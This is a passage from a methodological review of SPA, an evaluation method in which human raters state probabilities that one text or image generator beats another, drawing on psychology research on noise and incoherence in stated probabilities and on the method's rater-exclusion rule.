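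The reported averages give some sign that something like this happened. Raters gave babbage a 69% chance of being better than ada. They gave ada a 42% chance against the human authors, so the human authors had only a 58% chance of being better than ada. The human authors should have had a higher chance against ada than babbage did, because their grades were higher than babbage's and the percentages put them at the top of the chain from babbage through curie and davinci.

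The Bradley–Terry model can measure the mismatch, because log-odds add up along a chain. The steps from ada to babbage, curie, davinci and the human authors are 0.79, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.18. They sum to 1.80, which implies that the human authors should have an 86% chance against ada, far above 58%. After subtracting 7.5 points from every answer, the same calculation predicts 64%, close to the 65.5% in the adjusted table. A bonus of about 7.5 points would therefore make the five averages fit together well.

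The results could also be explained without the bonus if readers were divided over the human stories, with some ranking them above all four models and others below all four. If about 56% of readers were in the first group, the human authors would get roughly 56% against both ada and davinci, close to the 58% and 54% in the results. The significance levels give this explanation some support. The average for ada against the human authors was 8 points away from 50% but passed only the loosest threshold, whereas davinci's was 7.5 points away and passed the strictest, so the answers about ada and the human authors must have varied considerably more. The bonus may therefore have biased the answers, but the published averages do not show that it did.

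The writers' labels raise a similar problem, because every rater saw the smallest model as A, the next as B, and so on up to the human authors as E. A rater who had skimmed the stories, or who guessed that the writers appeared in order of quality, could have produced the expected ranking by favouring the later letter. This makes both the grades and the percentages less convincing as evidence that raters judged the writing, but since it would have affected both, it does not explain the difference between the two methods.

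Both problems are easy to avoid. SPA's optional reversed question can cancel the bonus for being named first. An indifferent rater who says 57.5% both times has given the system named first in the original question 57.5% and then 42.5%, which average to 50%. Alternatively, an evaluator can name X first for half of the raters and Y first for the other half, then subtract the second group's answers from 100% before averaging. This cancels the bonus across the group without an extra question, but it doesn't show how inconsistent each rater is, which requires asking the same rater in both directions. Giving each rater a different random assignment of letters would address the problem with the labels.

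### Replications and later use

Searches in early December 2026 found no replication of either experiment and no later study that used SPA to compare systems. The searches did not cover a citation index, so they could have missed a small study or one that used SPA only in passing.

A survey of current practice also suggests that the method has not caught on. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer pieces of generated text:

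| How raters gave their judgments | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 26% |
| Choices between pairs | 22% |
| Likert scales | 22% |
| Numeric scales | 21% |
| Sorting into categories | 13% |
| Rankings | 3% |

Some papers used more than one format. The survey has no category for stated probabilities, although a rare example could have been counted under numeric scales.

The number of people SPA needs may be one reason. Mei and colleagues found that the typical paper that reported its number of annotators had three, and that none of the 284 papers calculated in advance how large a sample it needed. Three raters can judge hundreds of outputs between them, but under SPA each rater gives only one percentage per pair of systems, and three percentages are far too few for a useful t-test. Researchers would have to recruit dozens of people for a job they now give to a few colleagues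 or students.

Researchers can no longer repeat the story experiment exactly through OpenAI's public service, because OpenAI listed all four of the GPT-3 models among the older models it would replace by 4 January 2024. They could still reanalyse the original raters' individual answers to see whether readers were divided over the human stories, but those answers wouldn't show how the raters would have answered the reversed questions.

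## How noisy are the probabilities that people state?

A rater who gives system X a 60% chance of being better might have said 45% or 75% an hour later. The story experiment can't measure this variation because its raters answered each question only once. The best measurements come from studies that asked the same people the same questions about weather, politics and health more than once.

### Asking the same person again

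In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed four experiments in which people, mostly students at a UK university, estimated probabilities such as the chance of rain on a random day in England or of an early general election. Each question came up three times. Answers varied most near the middle of the scale. Their fitted curves imply that when a person's answers to a question average 50%, the standard deviation is about 17 to 26 percentage points, depending on the experiment, compared with 7 to 9 points when the answers average 90%. Raters who find two systems about equally good will therefore give the least stable answers.

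Older and more varied groups of people also give inconsistent answers. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (De Bresser, 2016) compared two surveys of the same Dutch households, usually about a week apart, that asked people for their chance of living to 75, 80, 85 or 90. Only about one in five answers was the same both times. The correlations between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Random error of roughly 12 to 17 percentage points in each answer would produce correlations in this range.

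Some of the mismatch came from the scales, since one survey accepted any whole percentage and the other only whole numbers from 0 to 10. De Bresser therefore checked how often both answers could be roundings of the same belief. Under the most generous assumption about rounding, 61 to 77% of the pairs were consistent, depending on the target age. But under that assumption even 100% and 55% are consistent, because someone who answers 100% might have rounded any belief above one half to the nearest multiple of 100. If each person rounds in the same way throughout, the share of consistent pairs falls to between 32 and 46%.

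For ages 85 and 90, answers on the 0–10 scale were also about 10 to 12 points higher on average, a difference that more respondents would not remove. The scale may not be the cause, because the survey that used it also asked many more questions about health beforehand.

Repeated answers show how much people's answers vary, but measuring how far they are from the truth requires questions with known answers. In the touchscreen survey described in *Touching beliefs*, respondents gave an average of 34.5% for an event with a 40% chance and 46% for one with a 50% chance. The standard deviations were 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. They measure differences between people, but because the correct answer was the same for everyone, all of the spread was error.

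### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Most people round their answers. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines twelve years of answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. Answers other than multiples of 5 were rare and mostly close to 0 or 100. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. People may round to keep things simple or to signal that they have only a rough idea, and their answers don't show which.

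Rounding to the nearest 10 adds an error of about 3 points, which is small compared with random variation of 20 points. Rounding matters more when raters agree closely. If every rater believes that X has a 54% chance of being better and rounds to 50%, the average shows no preference, however many raters take part. When beliefs are more scattered, some raters round up and others down, and most of the error cancels. Raters who use only 0, 50 and 100 add larger errors, of as much as 25 points per answer.

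People who answer 50% may mean that they don't know, rather than that the probability is 50%. Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, have found suspiciously many answers of 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this excess disappeared when respondents saw an explicit scale instead of having to supply a number. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, attribute it to people using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to express not knowing.

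*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) tested this explanation by asking 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years. It then asked whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. The probabilities given by people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, so they contained less information about the person's real chances.

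Deleting every 50% answer would be a crude remedy. According to *What can we learn from the fifties?*, 50% answers make up at most 70% of the answers that the study identified as uninformative, so at least 30% of the uninformative answers would remain. Deletion would also discard the answers of people who really meant 50%. SPA's guidance is for raters to answer 50% when they have no idea which system is better. These answers pull the average toward 50% but don't change which system it favors. If half of the raters have no idea and the other half average 70%, the overall average is 60%.

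### Why answers drift towards the middle

People tend to give probabilities that are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. Costello and Watts (2014) showed in *Surprisingly Rational* that random error alone could produce it.

In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by going through m remembered episodes and counting those in which the event happened. Suppose it happened in T of them, so that her true estimate would be p = T/m. Each time she checks an episode, there is a chance d that she misreads it, counting a "yes" as a "no" or the reverse. On average she correctly counts T(1 − d) episodes and wrongly adds (m − T)d. Dividing the total by m gives

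average answer = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 0.1, a belief of 0.8 produces an average answer of 0.74, and a belief of 0.2 produces 0.26. A belief of 0.5 still produces an average of 0.5, because misreadings in the two directions cancel. The average answers for an event and its opposite still add up to 1, so checking their sum would not reveal this bias.

Costello and Watts tested the model by asking people for the probabilities of A, of B, of both together, and of at least one of them. The first two should add up to the same total as the last two. The model adds the same bias to each total, so the difference between them should average zero even though the individual answers are wrong. In two experiments, the average difference was very close to zero. For other combinations, the model predicts a remaining bias of one d, and these all showed about the same bias. It is hard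 to explain why the errors cancel if people use unrelated rules of thumb.

The rival explanation treats conservatism as sensible caution. In the model that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed, a person recalls or imagines only a few cases. If the event happened in the only case she can think of, 100% would be a rash estimate. She therefore adds b imaginary cases to each side before calculating the proportion. If the event happened in S of N cases, she answers (S + b)/(N + 2b). Her average answer is

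(Np + b)/(N + 2b),

which is the formula of Costello and Watts with d = b/(N + 2b). Someone who considers four cases and uses b = 0.5 has d = 0.1, and can answer only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%.

The models predict the same average answer but different amounts of variation around it. The table assumes four cases per judgment and d = 0.1. For the misreading model, it uses the version from Costello, Watts and Fisher's *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* in which people draw a random sample from memory.

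| Belief | Average answer in both models | Standard deviation if people misread cases | Standard deviation if people add imaginary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 20 points |
| 60% | 58% | 25 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 74% | 22 points | 16 points |
| 100% | 90% | 15 points | 0 points |

A person who is certain always recalls the same kind of case. Under the Bayesian sampler, she therefore always gives the same cautious answer, whereas misreading would make her answers vary. Sundh and colleagues compared the models on this difference, and the Bayesian sampler fitted better in all four experiments. They estimated that people considered about three to seven cases per judgment and that d was between 0.04 and 0.08, so a belief of 80% would be stated as 75 to 78% on average. The method can't rule out that people also misread some cases.

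Both models have to be extended to cover preferences. A rater who has read five stories by each writer has few episodes to recall, although she might imagine how the next stories would compare. Costello and colleagues argue that their model also covers imagined cases, but Sundh and colleagues find it odd that imagination would have the same errors as memory. The models also don't explain every bias. With d = 0.1, an event with a 40% chance should get an average answer of 42%, but the respondents in *Touching beliefs* gave 34.5%.

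Language models used as judges may have a similar problem. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked GPT-4 and three other models, all now obsolete, to estimate the chances of future events. Their answers also varied most near 50%, though less so in larger models.

Random error can make the same people look both underconfident and overconfident. Suppose equal numbers of people believe that an event has a 20%, 50% and 80% chance, and that each of them checks four cases with d = 0.1. Those who believe 80% say 74% on average, so they seem underconfident. But the average belief among those who say 100% is also 74%, because some of them have weaker beliefs and happened to recall four favourable cases. An evaluator who grouped people by their stated probabilities would conclude that the most confident raters were overconfident. Before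 correcting for underconfidence or overconfidence, she would need to know how much of it comes from noise.

### Why economists ask for percentages anyway

Economists have asked for percentages for decades despite this noise, because the usual alternative, a yes-or-no question about intentions, predicts behaviour less well. Juster published evidence of this in 1966, and Manski gave a theoretical reason in 1990. If 100 people each have a 40% chance of buying a car, about 40 will buy one, even though all 100 may truthfully say that they don't expect to.

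More generally, suppose that people say "yes" whenever their chance of buying is above one half. If 30% say "yes", the share who go on to buy could be anything from 15 to 65%. It would be 15% if everyone who said "yes" had a chance of just over one half and everyone else had no chance, and 65% if everyone who said "yes" was certain to buy and everyone else had a chance of just under one half. Asking for percentages and averaging them removes this ambiguity if people report their chances without bias.

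Later results support the use of percentages. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, cite election studies in which people's stated chances of voting for each candidate improved predictions based on ordinary polling questions. They also report that average survival estimates in the Health and Retirement Study were very close to official life tables. The Dutch results were much less accurate. Women put their chance of reaching 80 at 55 to 57% on average, but the life tables gave 74%.

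### How many votes is a percentage worth?

A noisy percentage can give a more precise estimate than a vote. Suppose every rater's true probability that X is better is 0.6, and each rater votes for X with that probability. A vote counts as 1 or 0, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stated probability with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is within the range that Sundh and colleagues found near the middle of the scale, has a variance of 0.04. That is one-sixth of the variance of a vote, so 20 raters who give percentages estimate the average as precisely as 120 who vote.

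This advantage depends on the errors averaging to zero. If raters' answers are also 0.05 too high or too low on average, the expected squared error with n raters is 0.05² + 0.04/n for percentages and 0.24/n for votes. The two are equal when 0.20/n = 0.0025, which gives n = 80. Above 80 raters, votes are the better estimate, because more raters reduce the noise but leave the bias. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points:

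| Raters | Votes | Percentages without bias | Percentages with a 5-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 80 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

The crossing point is very sensitive to the size of the bias. Conservatism with d = 0.08 would move a belief of 60% by only 1.6 points, and votes would become better than percentages only at about 780 raters. A 7.5-point bonus for the system named first, like the one that might explain the story results, would bring the crossing point down to 36 raters. The calculation assumes that votes are unbiased, but voters might also favour the first option, and percentages would then remain competitive for longer.

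The figure of six votes also assumes that all raters hold the same belief. If their beliefs differ, the percentages vary more, while the variance of the votes stays at 0.24. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the same average, one percentage is as informative as three votes. If 60% of raters are certain of X and the rest are certain of Y, one percentage is no more informative than one vote.

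Real raters seem to fall between these cases. The significance levels in the story experiment imply that the answers about ada and the human authors had a standard deviation of about 33 to 38 points, which would make each percentage worth about two votes. For davinci and curie, they imply a standard deviation of at most 24 points, which would make each percentage worth at least four votes.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a rater who is 60% sure of X votes at random, choosing Y 40% of the time. Suppose instead that she votes for whichever system she favours at that moment, and that her confidence in X is normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points. X then gets 69% of the votes, which overstates her average confidence but makes X's lead easier to detect. Under this assumption, one percentage is only about as useful as one and a half votes for testing which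 system is ahead. Percentages are therefore much more useful when the evaluator wants to know how sure raters are than when she only wants a ranking.

People do change their votes when asked again, though often less than the 48% of the time we would expect if each vote were a 60–40 lottery. PPC Land reports that Harvard researchers found people changed about 23% of their either-or answers when they faced the same question again. We would see that rate if each person chose her usual option 87% of the time. But these were survey questions, which may have been easier than choosing between two similar systems.

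### What better scales achieve

People round much more when they type a probability than when they mark it on a line. In a 2018 experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to one of three formats for questions about their health. Some typed a number, some clicked on a line from 0 to 100%, and the rest clicked on the line and then adjusted their answer in a magnified window. Of the typed answers, 31% were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with only 5% for either kind of line.

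Part of that drop was artificial, because the lines recorded two decimal places, so a click meant as 50% could register as 50.13%. After rounding to whole numbers, the shares were 32% for typing, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. The lines helped people with weak number skills most. Respondents rated the survey with the plain line slightly higher than the one with the magnifier.

The lines did not make answers noticeably less noisy overall. Averages and standard deviations did not differ consistently between formats, and answers in the two formats were about equally related to people's health and behaviour, with a slight advantage for the lines in a few comparisons. *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* describes a similar pattern for numerical estimates. Only typed answers clustered on round numbers, but they correlated with the correct answers about as well as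 answers on a scale did.

A percentage scale may also be no more reliable than a coarser one. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a scale from 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales and found the rating scales just as reliable. The reasons to prefer percentages are therefore their meaning as probabilities and the chance to check them against each other.

There is less evidence about other aids. Everyone in the Dutch experiment answered two warm-up questions about the weather, so it didn't test whether practice helps. It also didn't include ratio questions, such as how many times as likely one outcome is as another. SPA could easily include the follow-up question from Bruine de Bruin and Carman's 2012 study, in which people say whether their number is a good estimate or they don't know. With a third option for "the systems are equally good", this question would separate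 raters who answer 50% because they think the systems are equal from those who answer 50% because they don't know.

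## When do a rater's two probabilities fail to sum to one?

SPA assumes that the probability a rater gives to X being better and the probability she gives to Y being better add up to 100%. Support theory, the best-known psychological theory of such judgments, predicts the same whenever a question has two possible answers. On average, people's sums are usually close to 100%, but they can be far from it when the evidence fits both answers well or fits neither.

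### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler presented the theory in *Support Theory* (1994). Its starting point is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for A that a person has in mind. Her probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a rater's evidence that X is better has a strength of 6 and her evidence that Y is better has a strength of 4. She divides each strength by the total of 10, so she answers 60% when asked about X and 40% when asked about Y. Her answers sum to 100% whatever the strengths are, because she divides both by their total.

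With more than two options, people tend to lump the rivals together and underrate them. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) uses the example of a student who majors in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Someone who judges the chance of economics compares it with "not economics", which gets only a fraction w of the total support the other three majors would get separately. If each major has a support of 1 and w is 0.5, each gets a judged probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 40%, and the four answers sum to 160%. Psychologists call a sum above one subadditivity, because people judge the whole to be less likely than its parts combined. A sum below one is called superadditivity.

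Koehler and colleagues tested this on 115 Stanford students and staff, who were told one course a student had taken and gave the probability of each of four majors. Only 7 gave probabilities that totaled 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization than when it was French literature or modern physics. A separate group had rated the first two courses as closely related to all four majors. The researchers propose that w shrinks as the evidence for an option grows, so the better psychology fits, the less people think about what else the student might study.

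An evaluator who asks for the chance that each of five writers is the best should therefore expect totals above 100%. Asking about pairs avoids this problem, but only if a writer's support stays the same when the question is reversed. It can change with the rival. In *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments*, people judged a cyclist's chance of winning a simulated race, and the support for one outcome depended on the alternative. That contradicts part of the theory, but two answers about the same pair of cyclists could still sum to 100%.

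### What a correct sum can hide

The misreading model of Costello and Watts also predicts that a rater's two probabilities for a pair will sum to one, because the biases in the two answers cancel. A sum of one is therefore no evidence that either answer is unbiased.

For n options, the model adds an error of d to each answer while shrinking the beliefs themselves by a factor of 1 − 2d. The average total is

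(1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d,

which is 1 for two options and, with d = 0.1, 1.2 for four. Both theories thus predict a correct sum for pairs and an excess for longer lists. The experiment with college majors helps to separate them. Nothing in this formula depends on the evidence, so with a constant d every course should have produced the same total. Random misreading can't explain the higher totals for statistics and Western civilization unless people also misread more when the evidence fits every option.

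These are predictions about averages. If a rater's two answers have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is realistic near the middle of the scale, their sum has a standard deviation of about 28 points. A single sum of 115% is therefore weak evidence that she has misunderstood anything.

### When the evidence fits both options, or neither

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that people's probabilities can sum to less than one even with only two options. A natural explanation is that people can think of little evidence for the statement they are judging and overlook that they have just as little for the alternative. If they also overlook the alternative when there is plenty of evidence for both, their probabilities should sum to more than one.

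In *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, McKenzie (1998) produced errors in both directions by changing how people learned about the options. In one experiment, 75 students studied two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis. One group practised telling the two illnesses apart. The other group learned about each illness separately, by telling patients who had it from patients who didn't. All the students then judged new patients, each of whom had exactly one of the illnesses. They went through all 16 combinations of four symptoms twice, answering a question about one illness the first time and about the other the second time.

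The students who had learned about the illnesses separately gave a patient with all four symptoms about an 80% chance of having each of the two illnesses, for a sum of 159%. They gave a patient with no symptoms less than a 15% chance of each, for a sum of 27%. The students who had practised telling the illnesses apart gave answers close to 50% in all of these cases. If students suspected that some patients were healthy, that might explain the 27% but not the 159%. Afterwards, 36 of the 37 students in the separate-learning group also confirmed that every patient had exactly one illness.

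The two sums of 159% and 27% average 93%, which looks like a small error. Average sums near 100% are common, and in one study intelligence analysts' sums averaged 98% and 95%, but such averages may hide large errors in opposite directions. McKenzie therefore also measured how far each sum was from 100%, whatever the direction. Across the 16 combinations, the average distance was 39.0 points after separate learning and 16.7 points after practice at telling the illnesses apart. (He calls sums above one "superadditive", the reverse of the usual term.)

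In a follow-up with 172 students, half answered a question ending with "rather than" and the name of the other illness. Without those words, the separate learners' sums were almost 180% for the patient with every symptom and about 30% for the patient with none. Adding the words moved all four answers towards 50%, though the separate learners' sums were still less accurate than the other group's. The words made almost no difference to the students who already saw each symptom as evidence for one illness and against the other.

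Thinking about the rival also seems to take effort. In an earlier experiment in the series, separate learners reported whether single symptoms changed their confidence. They were about 0.6 seconds slower when their response accounted for the other illness, while the other group was hardly slower. A repeat found almost the same delay for separate learners, but the difference between the groups was smaller and no longer significant. If the effect is real, hurried raters may be especially likely to judge one system and forget the other.

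### Perfect sums and lopsided bets

People may also make their numbers add up without having weighed both sides. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, gave 440 students short scenarios with competing outcomes. In one, the last two candidates for an award were politicians who looked either both strong or both weak. Some students rated each candidate's chance in steps of 10%, and others chose from 11 phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain".

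Of the students who gave numbers, 79% gave probabilities that summed to exactly 100%. The average sum for the two politicians was 99% when both looked weak and 105% when both looked strong. If 79% of the sums were also exactly 100% when both looked strong, the rest averaged about 124%, so a modest average error can come from a minority of students with large errors.

The phrases were more sensitive to the evidence than the numbers were. When each phrase was scored from 0 to 10, the two scores added up to an average of 10.3 for weak candidates and 12.4 for strong ones. A total of 12.4 is not an error in itself, because "fairly likely" has no exact value. However, the total should have stayed about the same if students had become less confident in one candidate whenever they became more confident in the other. But in a scenario about whether someone was a lawyer or an engineer, stronger evidence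 slightly raised the totals for both words and numbers, and the difference between the two scales was not significant.

Windschitl then looked at bets, in an experiment where 372 students read descriptions of two people, Sally and Pat. Sally's description came from a box that held only politicians and journalists, and Pat's came from a box that held only librarians and elementary school teachers. Sally had a degree in communication, experience in public relations and signs of leadership, so she fitted both of her possible jobs. Pat was a rock climber who played bass in a band and had broken off two engagements, so he fitted neither of his.

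The students imagined betting five dollars on one of two statements. Half chose between "Sally is a politician" and "Pat is an elementary school teacher". The other half chose between "Sally is a journalist" and "Pat is a librarian". Someone who thinks Sally is more likely to be a politician than Pat is to be a teacher must also think she is less likely to be a journalist than he is to be a librarian. So if the students' beliefs were balanced, about half of all the bets should have been on Sally.

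| Share who bet on Sally | Bet first | Stated probabilities first |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Students whose probabilities summed to exactly 100% for both people | 63.6% | 50.0% |

Even students whose two probabilities summed to exactly 100% had favoured Sally if they bet first, but they showed no such preference if they stated the probabilities first. Windschitl concludes that asking for numbers made people divide a fixed 100% between the two jobs, and that this changed how certain they felt.

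The groups in the bottom row are not quite comparable, because 75% of the students who stated probabilities first gave perfect sums, compared with 65% of those who bet first. The top row doesn't have this problem, and the difference there is also significant. A more serious objection is that a student who thought both people's jobs were a toss-up might still have preferred to bet on Sally, because the student knew more that seemed relevant about Sally. After writing down two numbers, the student might have bet according to those numbers instead. In that case the student's bets were lopsided at first, but the underlying beliefs were always balanced. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but under either explanation, a perfect sum fails to predict what people had chosen before anyone asked them for a number.

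Asking raters for percentages may therefore change the preferences that an evaluator wants to measure. That could help if she wants a considered judgment of which system is better. If she wants to predict which chatbot people will pick on impulse, a quick choice might be a better predictor than two carefully balanced percentages.

### Two strong systems or two weak ones

None of these people were comparing AI systems, so applying the results to raters is an inference. The most likely problem is that a rater who has just read excellent stories by X partly judges whether X is good instead of whether X is better than Y. If Y is also good, she might give X a 60% chance of being better and, when the question is reversed, give Y 60% as well. If both are poor writers, she might give each of them 40%.

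An evaluator who asks in only one direction would mistake this effect for a preference. If she always names her new system first, it gains 10 points when both systems are strong and loses 10 when both are weak. As systems improve, new ones would seem to beat their predecessors by more, even if raters had no preference. The possible 7.5-point bonus in the story experiment was a simplification because it treated all five pairs alike. Comparing two weak writers, such as ada and babbage, might have produced a smaller bonus or even a penalty.

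SPA's design should limit the effect, because its question mentions both systems and raters in the story experiment saw the writers' responses to each prompt side by side, which encourages direct comparison. Still, "better than E" mentions E only as the standard for judging A, and doesn't prompt the rater to consider that E might be better. Adding "rather than E being better than A" would do so, but would make the question clumsier.

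Whether the two probabilities sum to one also depends on whether evidence for one answer counts directly against the other. Windschitl describes a 1993 experiment by Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick in which people judged 300 pairs of opposite statements, such as whether the Monroe Doctrine came before or after the founding of the Republican Party. On average, the two probabilities summed to almost exactly one, even though the two versions appeared in separate sessions. Anything a person remembers in favour of one order is evidence against the other, so she can hardly have strong evidence for both. By contrast, a good story by X is not evidence that Y writes badly. However, the result is an average over all 300 pairs, which might hide errors in opposite directions, as McKenzie's average did.

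Another mechanism could lower the sums even for strong systems. Windschitl discusses a theory by Brenner and Rottenstreich that people interpret a vague category more strictly when the question is about it than when it is the alternative. "Better" is vague enough for this to happen. A rater might accept that X is better only if its plots and its prose both beat Y's, then hold Y to the same strict standard in the reversed question, which would make both answers low.

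These effects oppose each other, so researchers need to measure the sums for real raters. They could ask raters about a pair of strong systems and a pair of weak ones, each in both directions, and compare the sums. The image experiment doesn't allow this comparison because it used only one pair of systems, one of which was deliberately worse.

### Ties

A sum below one is not always a mistake. If X and Y might be equally good, there are three possible outcomes, and

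P(X is better) + P(Y is better) = 1 − P(they are equally good).

A rater who sees a 30% chance of a tie and otherwise has no preference should answer 35% to both questions. Her answers are coherent even though they sum to 70%. A sum above 100%, however, is incoherent whether or not ties are possible. Sums below 100% should therefore be treated differently from sums above it when the instructions don't rule out ties.

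In the guidance from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 0% means the rater is certain that a writer is "no better", which allows for a tie, so a rater can follow the guidance correctly and still give two probabilities that sum to less than 100%. An evaluator who sees only a sum of 80% can't tell whether the rater thinks a tie is possible, found little evidence for either system, or gave two noisy answers.

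Ties can also distort the results when a rater is asked about only one of the two systems. Suppose she gives X a 50% chance of being better, Y a 20% chance, and a tie 30%. Her answer about X looks like indifference, although she thinks X is two and a half times as likely as Y to be better. If the evaluator also asks about Y, subtracts that answer from 100%, and averages the result with her answer about X, the estimate is (50 + 80) / 2 = 65%. This splits the chance of a tie equally between X and Y, so the estimate shows that she favors X.

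The check would be exact if the reversed question asked whether Y is at least as good as X. Exactly one of "X is better than Y" and "Y is at least as good as X" is true, so their probabilities must sum to 100% however likely a tie is. But the two questions would no longer have the same form, and raters may have trouble with "at least as good".

Alternatively, the evaluator could ask a third question about the chance that the systems are equally good. The three answers should then sum to 100%, but people's totals tend to be too high when they judge more than two outcomes. With d = 0.1, the misreading model predicts an average total of 110%. Having raters divide 100 points among the three outcomes would guarantee a correct total, but the evaluator could then no longer use it to check their coherence.

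### Asking together, apart, or of different people

McKenzie and Windschitl each put both questions to the same people, but in different ways:

| Experiment | How people met the two questions | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie, illnesses learned separately | Same person, in separate rounds | 159% if the symptoms fitted both, 27% if they fitted neither |
| McKenzie, illnesses learned by contrast | Same person, in separate rounds | About 100% in both cases |
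| Windschitl, two politicians | Same person, at the end of one scenario | 105% if both looked strong, 99% if both looked weak |
| Windschitl, Sally and Pat | Same person, in one set of questions | 100% for Sally, 85% to 91% for Pat |

Questions asked in separate rounds produced the largest errors, but also some of the most accurate sums. The experiments differed in their topics and evidence, and none varied the timing alone, so the table can't show how much timing matters. Pat's low sums show that asking both questions together does not guarantee a total of 100%. His description suggested neither job, so some students may have missed that he had to have one of the two.

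When the two questions appear together, a rater can answer the second by subtracting her first answer from 100%. A correct sum then shows that she knows the rule and paid attention, so the check can catch careless raters, but it is little evidence that her first answer was good. If Windschitl is right, seeing both questions also makes her consider the case for each system, which might improve her answers as well as their sum.

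Asking the two questions further apart tests whether a rater reaches consistent answers independently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked each person in the image experiment eight questions, two about each of four comparisons, so there was room to put the reversed question several places after the original. With more distance, the rater can rely less on memory, but the sum also reflects more of the ordinary variation between answers. An evaluator who separates the questions should therefore expect more sums that differ from one from equally competent raters.

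If different people answer in each direction, no rater can remember an earlier answer and subtract it from 100. This is the cleanest way to learn whether the wording favours the system named first, but it can't identify an incoherent individual, and it is less precise than asking everyone in both directions. Suppose that raters' beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each answer has a random error of the same size. If 45 raters answer in one direction and 45 in the other, the standard error of the average sum is about 6 points. If all 90 answer in both directions, with independent errors, it is about 3 points. The error is smaller because there are twice as many answers, and because a rater's liking for X raises one of her answers as much as it lowers the other, so differences in taste cancel in the sum.

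## What does excluding incoherent raters do to the result?

When an evaluator asks each question in both directions, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend excluding any rater whose two percentages total more than 110% for even one pair of systems. The aim is to remove people who don't understand probability, and the extra 10 points allow for noisy answers.

The researchers call this step optional and used it only in the image experiment. Each rater there compared four pairs, so each had four chances to fail the 110% rule. Of the 60 people they recruited, 29 remained. The basic exclusions removed some of the other 31, and the 110% rule removed the rest, but the paper doesn't give separate counts. If the basic exclusions removed the same share as in the story experiment, where they removed 10 of 100 people, then 54 people would have reached the 110% rule and 25 of them, or 46%, would have failed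 it.

### What the filter improved

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report two benefits of excluding incoherent raters. The remaining raters were more certain about which images were better, which made the effect larger. The answers to the two versions of each question also became symmetrical, which is an assumption of SPA. The conclusion stayed the same, since the averages favoured the images from ordinary prompts even before any raters were excluded.

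Much of the second benefit follows from the rule itself. Suppose five raters' totals for a pair are 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130%, an average of 110%. The rule removes the last two, and the other three average 100%. The averages are now symmetrical, although no rater has become more coherent. A rule that removes only high totals always lowers the average total, whether those totals came from confusion or chance.

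The paper also describes the excluded raters as more willing to put the better system above 50% than to put the worse one below 50%. Someone who gives the better system 80% and the worse one 45% has a total of 125%, so this description mostly restates why the paper excluded these raters.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that evaluators can't manipulate an SPA result by changing which system they name first. That conclusion depends on the filter, because the answers weren't symmetrical without it. It also rests on finding no significant difference among 29 people, and a modest difference could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample.

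The filter can itself create an order effect. Suppose raters are indifferent and coherent on average, but each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their two answers total 100% on average. Removing raters whose total exceeds 110% lowers that average to 94%, so whichever system the evaluator names first gets 47% instead of 50%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it gets 42%. Combining the answers from both directions cancels this bias.

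### How many coherent raters fail?

Under the same assumptions, the rule removes about 28% of coherent raters by mistake. If the error in each answer has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. A coherent rater's total then exceeds 110% about 8% of the time, because 110% is 1.41 standard deviations above 100%. The chance of passing four such tests is 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

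| Standard deviation of each error | Fail on one pair | Fail on at least one of 4 pairs | Fail on at least one of 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 28% | 56% |
| 7 points | 16% | 49% | 82% |
| 10 points | 24% | 67% | 94% |
| 20 points | 36% | 83% | 99% |

Five systems form ten pairs. With 10-point errors, applying the rule to all ten would exclude nearly every coherent rater.

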